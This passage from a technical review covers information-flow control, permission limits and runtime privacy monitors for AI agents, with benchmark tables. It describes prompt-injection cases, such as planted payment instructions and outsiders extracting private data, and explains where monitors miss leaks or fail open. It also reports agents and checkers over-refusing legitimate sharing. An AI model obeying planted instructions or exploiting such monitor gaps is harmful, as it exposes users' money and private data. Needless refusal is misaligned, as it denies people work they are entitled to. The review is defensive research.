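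The loss is hard to avoid in banking, for example, because many tasks there ask the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and do what it says. The checker cannot distinguish a bill the user wants to pay from a planted instruction to send money. GPT-4o caused other failures by mixing up variable names or calling tools it did not need. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

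The figure of zero attacks needs two qualifications. First, the labels were guaranteed to be correct, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. A real organisation has to decide which fields to trust without knowing where attacks will come from. Second, zero means that no attack broke the policy. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks, which the team inspected by hand and discounted. Across the designs they tested, these cases included calls that the checker had blocked and harmless-looking actions that the policy allowed, such as a Slack message without a link.

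An action can also pass the check when the agent has poor grounds for taking it. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious from the amount alone, without opening the untrusted description, and changed the password. The policy permitted this because the agent had read only trusted data.

### Later designs

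FIDES does not give its planning model the rules that the checker enforces, so the model may open a variable needlessly, and the checker may then block its next action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, a planner built on FIDES to avoid this. Prudentia gives the model the labels and policies, and prompts it to justify opening a variable and list its planned next actions. The checker still enforces the rules even if the model plans badly.

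Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items that each need a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of making ten decisions. Kolluri and colleagues did not offer this shortcut for releasing confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the recipient and situation.

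SPA, Girrens and Wang's design in which the model writes its whole plan before any tool runs, extends protection to later requests. An agent might save an invoice with a false account number on Monday and receive a request to pay it on Tuesday. SPA stores the invoice with its labels. On Tuesday the planning model receives only a description of the stored data, and when the program runs, it retrieves the account number with its original "untrusted" label.

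Flowsh, by Kim and colleagues, deals with the command line, where it is hard to predict what a command will do. It runs each command in a confined environment and observes which files and websites the command uses. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished and they have passed a check. Network requests cannot be taken back, so Flowsh checks each one before sending it.

The table gives the main results. For SPA, "without" means the same design with its label checks turned off, and for Flowsh it means a sandbox that permits everything.

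| System and model | Test | Attack success, without and with the constraint | Tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudentia; GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini | WASP, 84 cases on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites | 14.6–61.1%; 0% | 25.0–72.9%; 50.0–85.4% |
| SPA; GPT-5.4-nano | AgentDojo, 97 tasks and 949 attack runs | 0.4%; 0% | 53.0%; 29.0% |
| SPA; GPT-5.4-nano | The same 97 tasks, each split over several requests | 0.3%; 0.2% | 62.5%; 35.3% |
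| Flowsh; GPT-6.2 Sol, no approvals | 17 office and research tasks and 19 attack cases, three runs each | 100%; 0% | 94.1%; 58.8% |
| Flowsh; GPT-6.2 Sol, no approvals | Terminal-Bench, 89 command-line tasks, three runs each | No attacks | 77.9%; 61.8% |

On WASP, agents with Prudentia's constraint completed at least as many tasks as agents without it, for every model and site. Planted text had been distracting the unconstrained agents. But WASP has only two underlying user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to read anything untrusted. WASP therefore doesn't include the kind of task that caused trouble in banking.

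SPA's label checks added little protection in this test. When the agent wrote its plan in advance without the checks, only four attacks succeeded in 949 runs. The checks stopped those four but lowered task completion by 24 percentage points. They rejected about half of all plans, typically because the plans used an untrusted tool result in an action that required trusted data. Girrens and Wang did not test an ordinary agent alongside SPA, so the low number of successful attacks without the checks may partly reflect the newer model's own resistance to planted instructions. They also acknowledge that the benchmark rarely tests delayed threats like the Monday invoice, the problem SPA was meant to solve.

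The Flowsh test was harsher because Kim and colleagues assumed that once planted text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. Flowsh still blocked all 40 attack runs in which planted text reached the model, so its protection did not depend on GPT-6.2 Sol noticing the attack.

### How much work the constraints cost

These losses support the objection that strict constraints make agents useless, at least for some kinds of work. Without anyone to approve exceptions, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, including 15 with confidential data, but only 6 of the 27 runs that combined confidential and untrusted data. An unattended agent that must read outside email and private files in the same session would fail most of the time.

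For supervised work, the usual comparison makes the constraints look worse than they are. Kolluri and colleagues measure the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most $k$ human approvals:

$$\mathrm{TCR}@k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{\text{all tasks}}.$$

Earlier studies compared a constrained agent that was allowed no human approvals ($k = 0$) with an unconstrained agent that in effect had unlimited approvals, because the benchmark let it act without asking. In practice, many products make an unconstrained agent ask before each consequential action. Under that requirement, on AgentDojo with o3-mini, the unconstrained agent completed 24.3% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia, which are both constrained agents.

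Prudentia's planning also reduced the need for supervision. With o4-mini and no limit on approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of the tasks and needed 19.2 approvals across all tasks, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed 36.8.

Flowsh had a similar advantage when Kim and colleagues added an approver. It needed far fewer approvals than the permissive sandbox, but its completion rate was roughly 8 to 10 percentage points lower. On the office and research tasks, Flowsh completed 88.2%, compared with 96.1% for the sandbox, and needed 1.2 approvals per completed task instead of 6.7. On Terminal-Bench, it completed 67.8% instead of 77.5%, and needed 0.4 approvals per completed task instead of 9.7.

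However, this ideal approver allowed every legitimate action and refused every action an attacker had influenced. People who approve prompts without reading them would let some attacks succeed. Fewer prompts might make them more careful, but Kim and colleagues did not test that.

Some of Flowsh's failures were not inherent in the constraint. Of the 86 Terminal-Bench runs that Flowsh failed with an approver, 44 were on tasks that the permissive sandbox also failed every time. Another 21 needed a program to keep running in the background, which the prototype doesn't support. Flowsh also took 17–34% longer per completed task and used 17–55% more tokens, the units of text that AI companies usually charge for.

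The benchmarks also leave out the work of writing labels and policies. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, engineers who connect a new service through the company's labelling gateway must, for each tool, describe the format of its output, write a function that carries labels from inputs to results, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft's use of labels in its products is still at an early stage. The command-line version of GitHub Copilot has experimental label checks that cover only selected tools, and Microsoft (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

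### Narrower permissions as a simpler alternative

An organisation that does not want to label all its data could instead give agents narrower permissions. Progent does this with rules that run outside the model and restrict individual tool calls. For example, a rule might let an agent send email only to Alice and specify what happens when the agent tries another address.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that someone has to write these rules, and people make mistakes. Progent can also have a language model write the rules for each request and revise them during the task. With the prompts printed in *Progent* (2025), a model judges whether a tool call's result means the restrictions should change. This helps because useful agents need permissions that can change during a task, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*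 (2026) argues. But planted text in a tool result could lead the model to loosen the rules. Zhou and Zhang report that Progent requires approval before a policy expands, which reduces this danger but brings back some of the interruptions.

MiniScope starts from a plan and finds permissions that cover it. It takes into account that some permissions contain others, as permission to edit a calendar might include permission to read it. It also keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. But containment doesn't always determine which permissions are narrowest. If an agent could find the date of a meeting in either the calendar or the mailbox, neither permission contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MiniScope resolves such choices by giving permissions weights and minimising the total, and that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether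 there is only one best answer. Whoever sets the weights therefore makes part of the privacy decision.

Comparisons by Costa and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues included simple permission limits, which gives some idea of how well the general approach works. In the AgentDojo experiment, a filter that prompted the model to discard unnecessary tools before it started work reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20. This is a large improvement from a very simple measure, but the remaining attacks could use tools that the task needed.

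Kim and colleagues tested two sandboxes with fixed lists of permitted files and websites. The standard one resembled the settings of an existing coding agent. Without approvals, it completed 76.5% of the office and research tasks, compared with 58.8% for Flowsh. It let through 3 of 39 attack runs, all repeats of one attack. The stricter one stopped every attack but completed only 47.1% of the same tasks and 2.2% of Terminal-Bench. For unattended work with moderately sensitive data, the standard sandbox may well be the better choice. With an ideal approver, Flowsh completed more tasks than either sandbox.

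Fixed permissions also have a gap that none of these attack counts measure. A rule that allows email only to Alice does not stop the agent from sending her someone's medical details. Labels can stop this if Alice is not on the data's reader list. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore divides least privilege into several limits: which tools the agent can see, whether it needs the tool at this step, which recipient or file it names, how much data comes back, and what it can delegate. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such limits, and recommends counting wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users along with the attacks prevented.

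### Telling a model to protect data

Every attack described so far relied on planted instructions, but an outsider can also write to an agent directly and try to obtain information that its owner has not agreed to share. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses this situation to compare instructions with information-flow control. In one scenario, a man's former wife tries to learn his mental health diagnosis from an agent that has access to it.

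The experiment covered 105 scenarios, each run three times with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged whether information had leaked. The results include the leak rate per item and per run, with a run counted as a leak if at least one item got out.

Five defences relied on a language model following its instructions. Three were prompts from earlier research, which an automated search had developed by pitting attackers against defenders. The second prompt told the agent to verify who was asking, request the owner's consent and wait for an answer. The other two defences were a general privacy prompt and a model instructed to filter outgoing messages.

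The sixth defence, FlowSeal, enforces its rules outside the agent. It stores sensitive records with labels that name their owners, and tracks which records the agent has read. Software intercepts every attempt by the agent to write or share something. It allows messages to trusted recipients and stops those to blocked ones. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the message with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model is not given the conversation, so the outsider has no direct way to argue with it.

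In the table, A2 and A3 are attack strategies from the earlier research, and CWL, SOA and CDA are new. Each cell gives the leak rate per item and then per run, in percent, except in the last column, which gives the share of harmless requests the agent handled successfully.

| Defence | A2 | A3 | CWL | SOA | CDA | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First searched prompt | 3.4 / 4.4 | 3.6 / 5.8 | 31.8 / 32.9 | 54.7 / 54.7 | 13.3 / 13.1 | 75.9 |
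| Second searched prompt | 1.9 / 1.9 | 3.0 / 3.8 | 52.2 / 53.6 | 75.6 / 76.8 | 43.8 / 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Third searched prompt | 1.2 / 1.3 | 1.7 / 2.2 | 51.8 / 52.3 | 69.7 / 70.5 | 39.7 / 39.3 | 60.7 |
| General privacy prompt | 14.3 / 18.8 | 32.5 / 38.8 | 89.9 / 97.8 | 67.7 / 75.5 | 43.8 / 48.6 | 56.8 |
| Outgoing filter | 19.2 / 25.7 | 18.6 / 25.6 | 62.2 / 72.7 | 54.2 / 64.7 | 63.9 / 75.7 | 25.1 |
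| FlowSeal | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 2.2 / 2.2 | 72.4 |

The searched prompts stopped the attacks they had been developed against very well, and each version did better than the last. Against the new attacks, however, the second and third versions leaked far more than the first. Fixed benchmarks can overstate protection against attackers who adapt, so FlowSeal's low rates may overstate its protection too.

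Agents leaked much less under FlowSeal than under any of the instructions, and they handled nearly as many harmless requests as they did under the best of them. The result held with two other models as the agent. On CWL, GPT-4.1-mini leaked 59.2% of items under the second searched prompt and 1.9% under FlowSeal, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked 61.9% under the prompt and 0.6% under FlowSeal. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, when a model only advised agents on whether to share, they leaked 34.7% of items and leaked something in 48% of runs. FlowSeal reduced both figures to zero, although this test counted only information that the agent copied word for word.

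FlowSeal includes its own instructions, which tell the agent how the protection works and how to request consent. Shim and colleagues removed FlowSeal's parts one at a time, which gives a cleaner comparison between instructing the model and blocking the transfer. These figures are for CWL.

| Version of FlowSeal | Leak rate per item / per run (%) | Harmless requests handled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5 / 1.0 | 72.4 |
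| Blocking without the instructions | 8.8 / 9.2 | 74.4 |
| Instructions without the blocking | 28.4 / 32.2 | 81.2 |
| Complete, but the release check always refuses | 1.3 / 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Complete, but the release check always approves | 24.9 / 28.1 | 79.4 |

Intercepting transfers protected data better than telling the model to protect it. About three times as many items leaked with instructions alone as with interception alone, and combining the two worked best.

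But FlowSeal can still let a forbidden transfer through, because its release check is a language model and can make mistakes. The last two rows show what happened when Shim and colleagues replaced that model with a fixed response. With automatic refusal for unknown recipients, the agent could not complete any harmless requests. With automatic approval, most of the protection disappeared. The experiment therefore supports moving the judgement somewhere the outsider can't influence it more than it supports doing without judgement.

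FlowSeal also blocked sharing that the owner would have wanted. In a separate test where the request was legitimate and the owner would consent if asked, only 32.7% of the requested items reached the person asking under FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under the searched prompts and the outgoing filter. Agents under FlowSeal asked for consent an average of 0.71 times per run, compared with about once under the other defences. The added financial cost was small, at about $0.017 more per run than an agent with no defence, and runs took 37% longer.

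### Label creep in teams of agents

If one agent accumulates too many restrictions, an organisation could divide the work among several agents so that only some handle sensitive data. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates this to find out how much the arrangement of the agents matters.

Their simulation has two labels, low and high sensitivity. An agent acquires the high label when it calls a sensitive tool or receives information from an agent that has the label, and it keeps the label for the rest of the task. Nothing can remove it. The measure of lost utility is

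$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{tool calls that introduce or carry the high label}}{\text{all tool calls}}.$$

Suppose one agent makes 20 tool calls and the fourth opens the payroll file. Every call from the fourth onwards has the high label, so the loss is 17/20, or 85%. If a separate payroll agent made three of the calls and no other agent needed its results, the loss would be 3/20, or 15%.

Gregory and colleagues first varied the layout of the network. In a mesh, every agent can message every other agent directly. In a star, messages pass through a central coordinator, in a hierarchy they pass through managers, and in a ring each agent is linked to two neighbours. The simulation also included five random networks with different numbers of links, and an ideal network for each task with exactly the direct links that task needed. For the main comparison, five agents worked on 1,000 randomly generated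 tasks. Each task had 20 tool calls, 4 to 20 of which were sensitive.

The best predictor of the loss was density, the share of possible direct links that a network has. Across the nine fixed layouts, its rank correlation with lost utility was as strong as −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser layout always lost less. The average number of steps between agents had a correlation of up to 0.87, so layouts with longer paths tended to lose more. Both results occur because an intermediate agent that passes on a message picks up the label even if it has no use for the information.

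A correlation of 0.96 measures how consistent the ranking is, not how large the differences are. With four sensitive calls, the star lost only about 5 percentage points more than the ideal network, the hierarchy about 4 and the ring about 3. Most of the loss came from the tasks themselves.

The loss also fell as the number of agents rose from 5 to 20, because each agent's separate memory limited how far labels spread. But the number of links to monitor grew from 10 in a mesh of 5 agents to 190 in a mesh of 20. A sparser random network came close to the mesh's performance with far fewer links.

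Gregory and colleagues also compared spreading the sensitive tools randomly among the agents with giving them to a few specialists. Using specialists lowered the loss for every layout and system size tested. It made the choice of layout matter more, because a coordinator that handles the specialists' messages can spread their labels to all the other agents.

The simulation cannot show how many tasks would fail, because no language model took part and no task was completed or blocked. The measure counts every call with a high label as a loss, but many such calls are acceptable, such as sending a payroll summary to the payroll manager. In the Flowsh experiment, agents completed all 15 runs that used confidential but trusted data, under a policy that allowed them to release it. Real agents might also choose a different plan when they met a restriction, as Prudentia tries to do, or keep sensitive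 text in variables, as FIDES does. The tasks were random graphs, which may not resemble the dependencies between tasks in an office.

The results still suggest giving sensitive tools to only a few agents and letting agents that need to exchange information do so directly. However, even the ideal network lost utility, so a better layout would reduce the number of decisions about releasing data, but someone would still have to make the rest.

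## Experiments on monitoring data flows

A runtime monitor can work without complete labels, but it usually can't guarantee that it will stop every leak. A monitor that observes one run at a time can rule out leaks only by also blocking some harmless actions, so most are designed to tolerate a few leaks. Experiments can measure how many leaks a monitor stops and how much useful work it disrupts.

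### Where a monitor looks and how it decides

A monitor can check what an agent reads, what it plans to do, or what it sends out. In the example of the agent that prepares a report from approved records, a monitor on the reading side would detect the agent opening the larger dataset. A monitor that checks plans could flag the upload before it began. A monitor on the sending side would detect the upload request and could block it.

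It is not enough to monitor only what an agent reads, only what it plans or only what it sends. An agent often has good reason to read something it should not share, so a record of what it read gives little reason to object. A plan can omit details, and the agent can depart from it. An outgoing message shows what data is about to leave but not where the data came from. Pandey and colleagues proved that an auditor who sees only messages usually cannot tell how much they leak.

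The monitor also has to act in time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) score monitors against a window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the harmful goal, and they count any later flag as a failure. In their prompt injection cases, the median window was two messages long.

The simplest way for a monitor to decide is by a fixed rule, such as blocking any message that contains a card number. Rules are fast and predictable, but they miss cases their designers did not foresee. A second language model can judge whether a message suits its recipient, but this takes extra computing and the model makes some mistakes. Designers can also combine the two. The monitor in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses rules for clear cases and sends the rest to a model. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark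 of leaks between cooperating agents, likewise got its most accurate leak detection by combining pattern rules with a model.

### An inventory of what the agent has read

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *AgentPrivArena*, tested the monitor AgentPrivAudit, which tracks both the reading and the sending of data. It uses a second model as both extractor and arbiter.

1. The agent reads some records, such as emails or shared pages. It receives them unchanged.
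2. The extractor reads the same records along with the user's request, and adds what it finds to an inventory. Each entry gives the sender, the intended recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the conditions for sharing it. The extractor may also pass the agent a short note of advice.
3. When the agent tries to send or post something, the arbiter checks the draft against the inventory. It can pass an item, abstract it by replacing specific details with general ones, or block it.
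4. If the arbiter rejects a draft, the agent writes another and the arbiter checks that one too.

The fields in the inventory come from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flowing in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. For example, it is appropriate to share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with an employer. The arbiter therefore checks by default whether it is appropriate for this person to share this fact with this recipient, through this channel and for this purpose. Wang and Zhang also tried two simpler questions: whether the fact identifies someone other than the user, and whether the task requires it.

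The test used real open-source software for email, calendars, chat, social media and shared pages, filled with invented records that the agent had to find. Five models each attempted 389 tasks, with GPT-5.4 as extractor and arbiter throughout. Three other models then judged the agent's final action, and a task counted as a leak if at least two of them judged that the action disclosed a protected fact. They also scored helpfulness from 0 to 3.

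| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-Flash-2.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak rate (%), no protection | 33.4 | 40.3 | 46.5 | 54.8 | 58.8 | 46.8 |
| Leak rate (%), privacy prompt | 27.1 | 37.6 | 44.5 | 52.1 | 53.9 | 43.0 |
| Leak rate (%), audit asking "does it identify someone?" | 23.7 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 28.8 | 31.4 | 26.5 |
| Leak rate (%), audit asking "does the task need it?" | 20.5 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.5 | 22.4 | 19.7 |
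| Leak rate (%), audit asking "is it appropriate?" | 17.3 | 18.1 | 16.2 | 18.1 | 19.3 | 17.8 |
| Helpfulness, no protection | 2.68 | 2.56 | 2.54 | 2.61 | 2.58 | 2.60 |
| Helpfulness, audit asking "is it appropriate?" | 2.64 | 2.48 | 2.59 | 2.61 | 2.64 | 2.59 |

The audit removed more than half of the leaks with almost no average loss of helpfulness, while a prompt asking the agent to respect privacy achieved little. The prompt's vague wording was not the main problem. When Wang and Zhang put the arbiter's three questions into the agent's own instructions, four of the models still leaked in 40.7% of tasks on average, compared with 21.7% when the audit enforced the same questions. Shim and colleagues found similar results with FlowSeal. Every audited run combined the inventory, the second model and the power to reject drafts, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one of them alone.

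A further test suggests that the choice of auditor matters more than the choice of agent. Wang and Zhang tested GPT-5.4 and Grok-4-20 in both roles. The two agents' leak rates differed by 22.7 percentage points without an audit, but by only 1.6 points when they shared an auditor. Replacing the better auditor with the weaker one raised leakage by 6 to 10 points. An organisation that buys agents from several suppliers could therefore focus on having one good monitor.

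The audit did very little to stop agents from reading protected facts. Without protection, 79.2% of these facts entered the agent's context, compared with 74.2% under the best audit. The agents opened slightly different records but did not read less. Preventing an agent from opening a medical file at all, or its supplier from receiving the file, would require narrower permissions.

Even on the sending side, about one task in six leaked. Wang and Zhang attribute most of these leaks to the extractor, which omitted from the inventory 29.5% of the protected facts that the agent had read. The arbiter can't check facts that are missing from the inventory, so a stricter arbiter would help less than a more thorough extractor.

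The average helpfulness score also obscures some bad outcomes. In one task, a colleague asks about a patient's appointment in a public team channel. The arbiter rejected a vague reply about follow-up care, then one that gave only the day. The agent then wrote that it couldn't share appointment details there. This protected the patient, but all three judges gave the reply zero for helpfulness. Complete failures like this one weren't more common overall with the audit (11.1% of actions) than without it (12.4%), but the audit can't detect when it has removed the useful answer along with the private information.

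In another task, a user's father writes to her in a shared channel. The arbiter refused a reply that began with "Dad" because the greeting would reveal their relationship to everyone else there. Wang and Zhang count this as a success that no rule about names would have achieved, but many families would find the refusal absurd. What is appropriate depends on norms that the model has to guess unless someone states them.

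Auditing roughly doubled the number of tokens per task, mostly because the agent had to work with the inventory and advice in its context. The design lets messages through if the audit breaks down, so Wang and Zhang warn against relying on it where an attacker could cause a breakdown.

### Checking the plan before the agent acts

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) moves the check earlier. The system first rates how sensitive the requested data is. A planner then drafts the steps and records whose data each piece is, why it exists and who would receive it. Another stage estimates what each recipient could work out by combining the new information with what they already know. After a further check of each flow, a final stage approves the plan, blocks it, sends it back for changes or consults the user.

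The stage that simulates inferences addresses a kind of leak that most monitors don't check for. For example, a message that mentions only "medical hardship" looks discreet, but a hospital that is owed money can match it with its own clinical records. Lahjouji and Colaco's survey found that defences focused least on leaks in which someone infers a fact or pieces it together over a session. Information-flow control was the only mechanism in the survey that addressed both. PrivacyFlow tries to address them through a model's judgement.

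PrivacyFlow does not force the agent to follow the approved plan. The executing model receives the plan as guidance and keeps its access to the tools, so PrivacyFlow relies partly on the model following instructions. Staab and colleagues chose this design because rigid plans fail when the agent runs into something unexpected.

The PrivacyBench benchmark contains 986 sequences of office and personal tasks, with 5,873 steps in total. New emails, notes and calendar entries arrive between steps. Each sensitive fact has a list of people who may know it, much like the reader lists in information-flow control, except that the agent never sees the list and has to infer it from the situation. Two instances of the same model judged each step, one checking whether the agent leaked a sensitive fact and the other whether it completed the step.

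| Model | Steps without a leak (%), base agent and PrivacyFlow | Sequences without a leak (%) | Average task score (0–1) | Steps in which PrivacyFlow consulted the user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.2; 96.6 | 51.6; 81.7 | 0.846; 0.759 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5; 95.0 | 52.9; 75.1 | 0.970; 0.942 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4; 93.4 | 37.8; 68.8 | 0.964; 0.909 | 25.3 |
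| GPT-5.4 | 83.4; 95.1 | 38.3; 75.3 | 0.922; 0.766 | 89.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 68.1; 90.7 | 13.0; 58.8 | 0.892; 0.780 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.5; 94.0 | 14.6; 69.8 | 0.902; 0.716 | 63.4 |

The difference between steps and sequences matters for anyone who plans to leave an agent running. With PrivacyFlow, Gemini 3.8 Flash got through 95.0% of steps without a leak, which sounds reassuring. If leaks strike each step independently, the chance of getting through six steps is

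$$0.95^6 \approx 0.74,$$

and Staab and colleagues measured 75.1% for whole sequences. By the same arithmetic, an agent that handles fifty such steps a week would get through the week without a leak about 8% of the time. A benchmark that scores one action per task therefore gives a flattering picture of continuous use.

Between 85.6% and 92.3% of the base agents' leaks happened on steps that the agent completed successfully, so a user who checks only whether the email was sent and answered the question would miss most of them.

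PrivacyFlow lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's task score very little but DeepSeek V3.2's by about a fifth. Much of the damage was unrelated to privacy. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow removed 382 leaks, introduced 57 new ones and caused 240 new task failures. Of those failures, 201 came on steps where the agent leaked nothing with or without PrivacyFlow. They typically happened because the plan left out a detail or gave a wrong recipient, so a better planner could recover some of the lost work without reducing protection.

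Counting every disclosure the user approved as acceptable raises the share of GPT-5.4's sequences without a leak from 75.3% to 98.2%. But GPT-5.4 consulted the user in nearly nine steps out of ten, and the "user" was another model that approved most requests. Even with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which seldom consulted the user, PrivacyFlow took 3.9 times as long as the base agent and used 2.9 times as many tokens.

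About half of the 200 remaining leaks that Staab and colleagues examined came from sharing more than the task required, such as giving a full street address to someone who only needed to confirm a ZIP code. A simple privacy instruction helped no more here than in AgentPrivArena. It changed the share of leak-free steps by at most 3.2 percentage points, and lowered it for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### How far to trust a model's verdict

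Most of these figures depend on language models to judge whether a leak occurred. Staab and colleagues provide an unusually direct check on those judgments. They also ran PrivacyFlow on PrivacyLens, an older benchmark of 493 cases in which an agent writes a single final message. The judge model scored 91 cases as privacy failures. On closer review, the team found that only 47 were the agent's fault. Nine were too ambiguous to call, and the other 35 came from mistakes in the test cases or by the judge.

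When Staab and colleagues rechecked the failed cases for both privacy and task completion, the share of cases in which PrivacyFlow passed on both counts rose from 75.5% to 86%. The recheck covered only failures, so it could only raise the share. If the judge overlooked leaks among the 402 cases it scored as private, those cases are still counted as private. The paper gives corrected figures only for PrivacyFlow, so the fair comparison with the unprotected agent's 48.5% is the uncorrected 75.5%.

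The recheck also affects AgentPrivArena, because Wang and Zhang built its 389 tasks from PrivacyLens scenarios and copied the lists of protected facts word for word. Some of the faulty test cases may have carried over, so part of the remaining 17.8% may not be leakage. Wang and Zhang had prepared cases for human reviewers but had no verdicts yet.

The size and direction of the distortion depend on how common leaks are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out the arithmetic. Let $\theta$ be the true leak rate, $s$ the share of real leaks that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of harmless cases it wrongly calls leaks. The measured rate is

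$$m = s\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

The model judge in *AgentLeak* provides realistic values for $s$ and $f$. In a test on 1,000 passages, it missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages, so $s = 0.926$ and $f = 0.048$. If half of all cases leak, the measured rate would be 48.7%, which is close to the true rate. If only 2% leak, it would be 6.6%, more than three times the true rate. False alarms therefore inflate the measured rate most when a monitor works well and few cases leak.

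With known error rates, a researcher can work backwards:

$$\theta = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

This means having people label a sample of cases and comparing their labels with the judge's. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that human mistakes carry through into the corrected estimate, so people need to label the sample carefully.

Comparisons between systems are harder to correct for judge errors than single scores are. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a correction measured on one system may not hold for another. This may apply to AgentPrivAudit, which often replaces a specific fact with a vague one. Judging whether "ongoing care" discloses an illness is harder than judging whether "diabetes" does, and Wang and Zhang's judges agreed with one another less on the messages that the best audit let through. The drop from 46.8% to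 17.8% is too large for plausible judge errors to explain, but the difference between 19.7% and 17.8%, which separates two of the audit's questions, is much less certain.

Agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right, because three models following the same written instructions can make the same mistake. In PrivacyBench, the judge came from the same model family that wrote the scenarios and played the user. An automated review of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 292 failed steps in PrivacyBench found that the user or the context had arguably authorised the disclosure in 92 of them. Counting those 92 as acceptable would raise the share of leak-free sequences from 75.1% to 82.4%.

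### Data protection rules as checks on events

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) avoids most of this problem by using a program to determine whether an attack succeeded. Its monitor, C-Trace, turns four principles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, into fixed rules about a sequence of events.

C-Trace logs each user message, tool call, tool result and reply, along with consents and requests for erasure. For each event, it records the kinds of personal data involved and the purposes served. The company supplies a policy that lists its declared purposes, the data each purpose needs, and the purpose of each tool. Before an event goes through, C-Trace checks it against the log so far and can forward it, remove the unnecessary data or block it.

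Kahani and colleagues tested the rules on agents for shopping, air travel, medical records and opening bank accounts. They wrote one family of attacks for each rule and ran 400 dialogues per family. Half of the dialogues were variations generated by a program, and the other half began with a hostile prompt from a published collection.

| Principle | What C-Trace checks | Attack | Violations without a monitor, out of 400 |
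|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The log shows consent for a purpose before the agent uses data for it, unless the policy exempts that purpose | The user falsely claims to have consented | 318 |
| Purpose limitation | Every purpose is on the company's declared list | The user asks the agent to reuse data for something else, such as analytics | 239 |
| Data minimisation | A tool call contains only data that its purpose needs | The user asks the agent to record a birth date and ID number for a refund | 306 |
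| Erasure | No event after an erasure request discloses that person's data | The user asks the agent to recall an erased customer's details | 170 |

All four checks depend on earlier events in the dialogue or on the company's declared purposes. In the consent attack, for example, a customer writes that they agreed to marketing yesterday and asks to join the mailing list. The tool call contains an email address and looks normal. C-Trace blocks it because the company's opt-in system never recorded consent, and a customer's claim in a chat does not count as consent. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that recognises personal data in text, examined the same events one at a time and let 98% of the consent attacks on the shopping agent succeed.

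With C-Trace running, none of the 1,600 attacks succeeded, and it raised no false alarms in 400 harmless dialogues. The perfect score mostly confirms that the rules work as written, because the program that scored the attacks read the same log and policy as the monitor. As long as the notes about each event were accurate, the monitor was bound to catch every violation.

The results with inaccurate notes are more informative. When Kahani and colleagues randomly deleted 10% of the notes about data types, C-Trace missed up to 12% of the violations, depending on the agent and the rule. When they added wrong notes at the same rate, it raised false alarms in up to 16% of harmless dialogues. At a noise rate of 50%, it missed up to 60% of violations and raised false alarms in up to 54% of harmless dialogues. The purpose limitation check remained reliable at every noise rate because it uses purposes,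 not data types. C-Trace therefore has much the same weakness as AgentPrivAudit, whose arbiter could act only on what the extractor had detected. Real extractors also do not fail at random, so one that can't recognise an address in a foreign format, for example, will miss it every time.

The team also checked whether the rules capture the law by giving another model the text of the GDPR and asking it to label a sample of 251 violations. The model agreed with the scoring program on 88% of them, but on only 71% of those concerning consent. Kahani and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on consent to real uncertainty about when a customer service channel needs consent for a new use. Software can apply either reading consistently, but someone with authority has to choose one.

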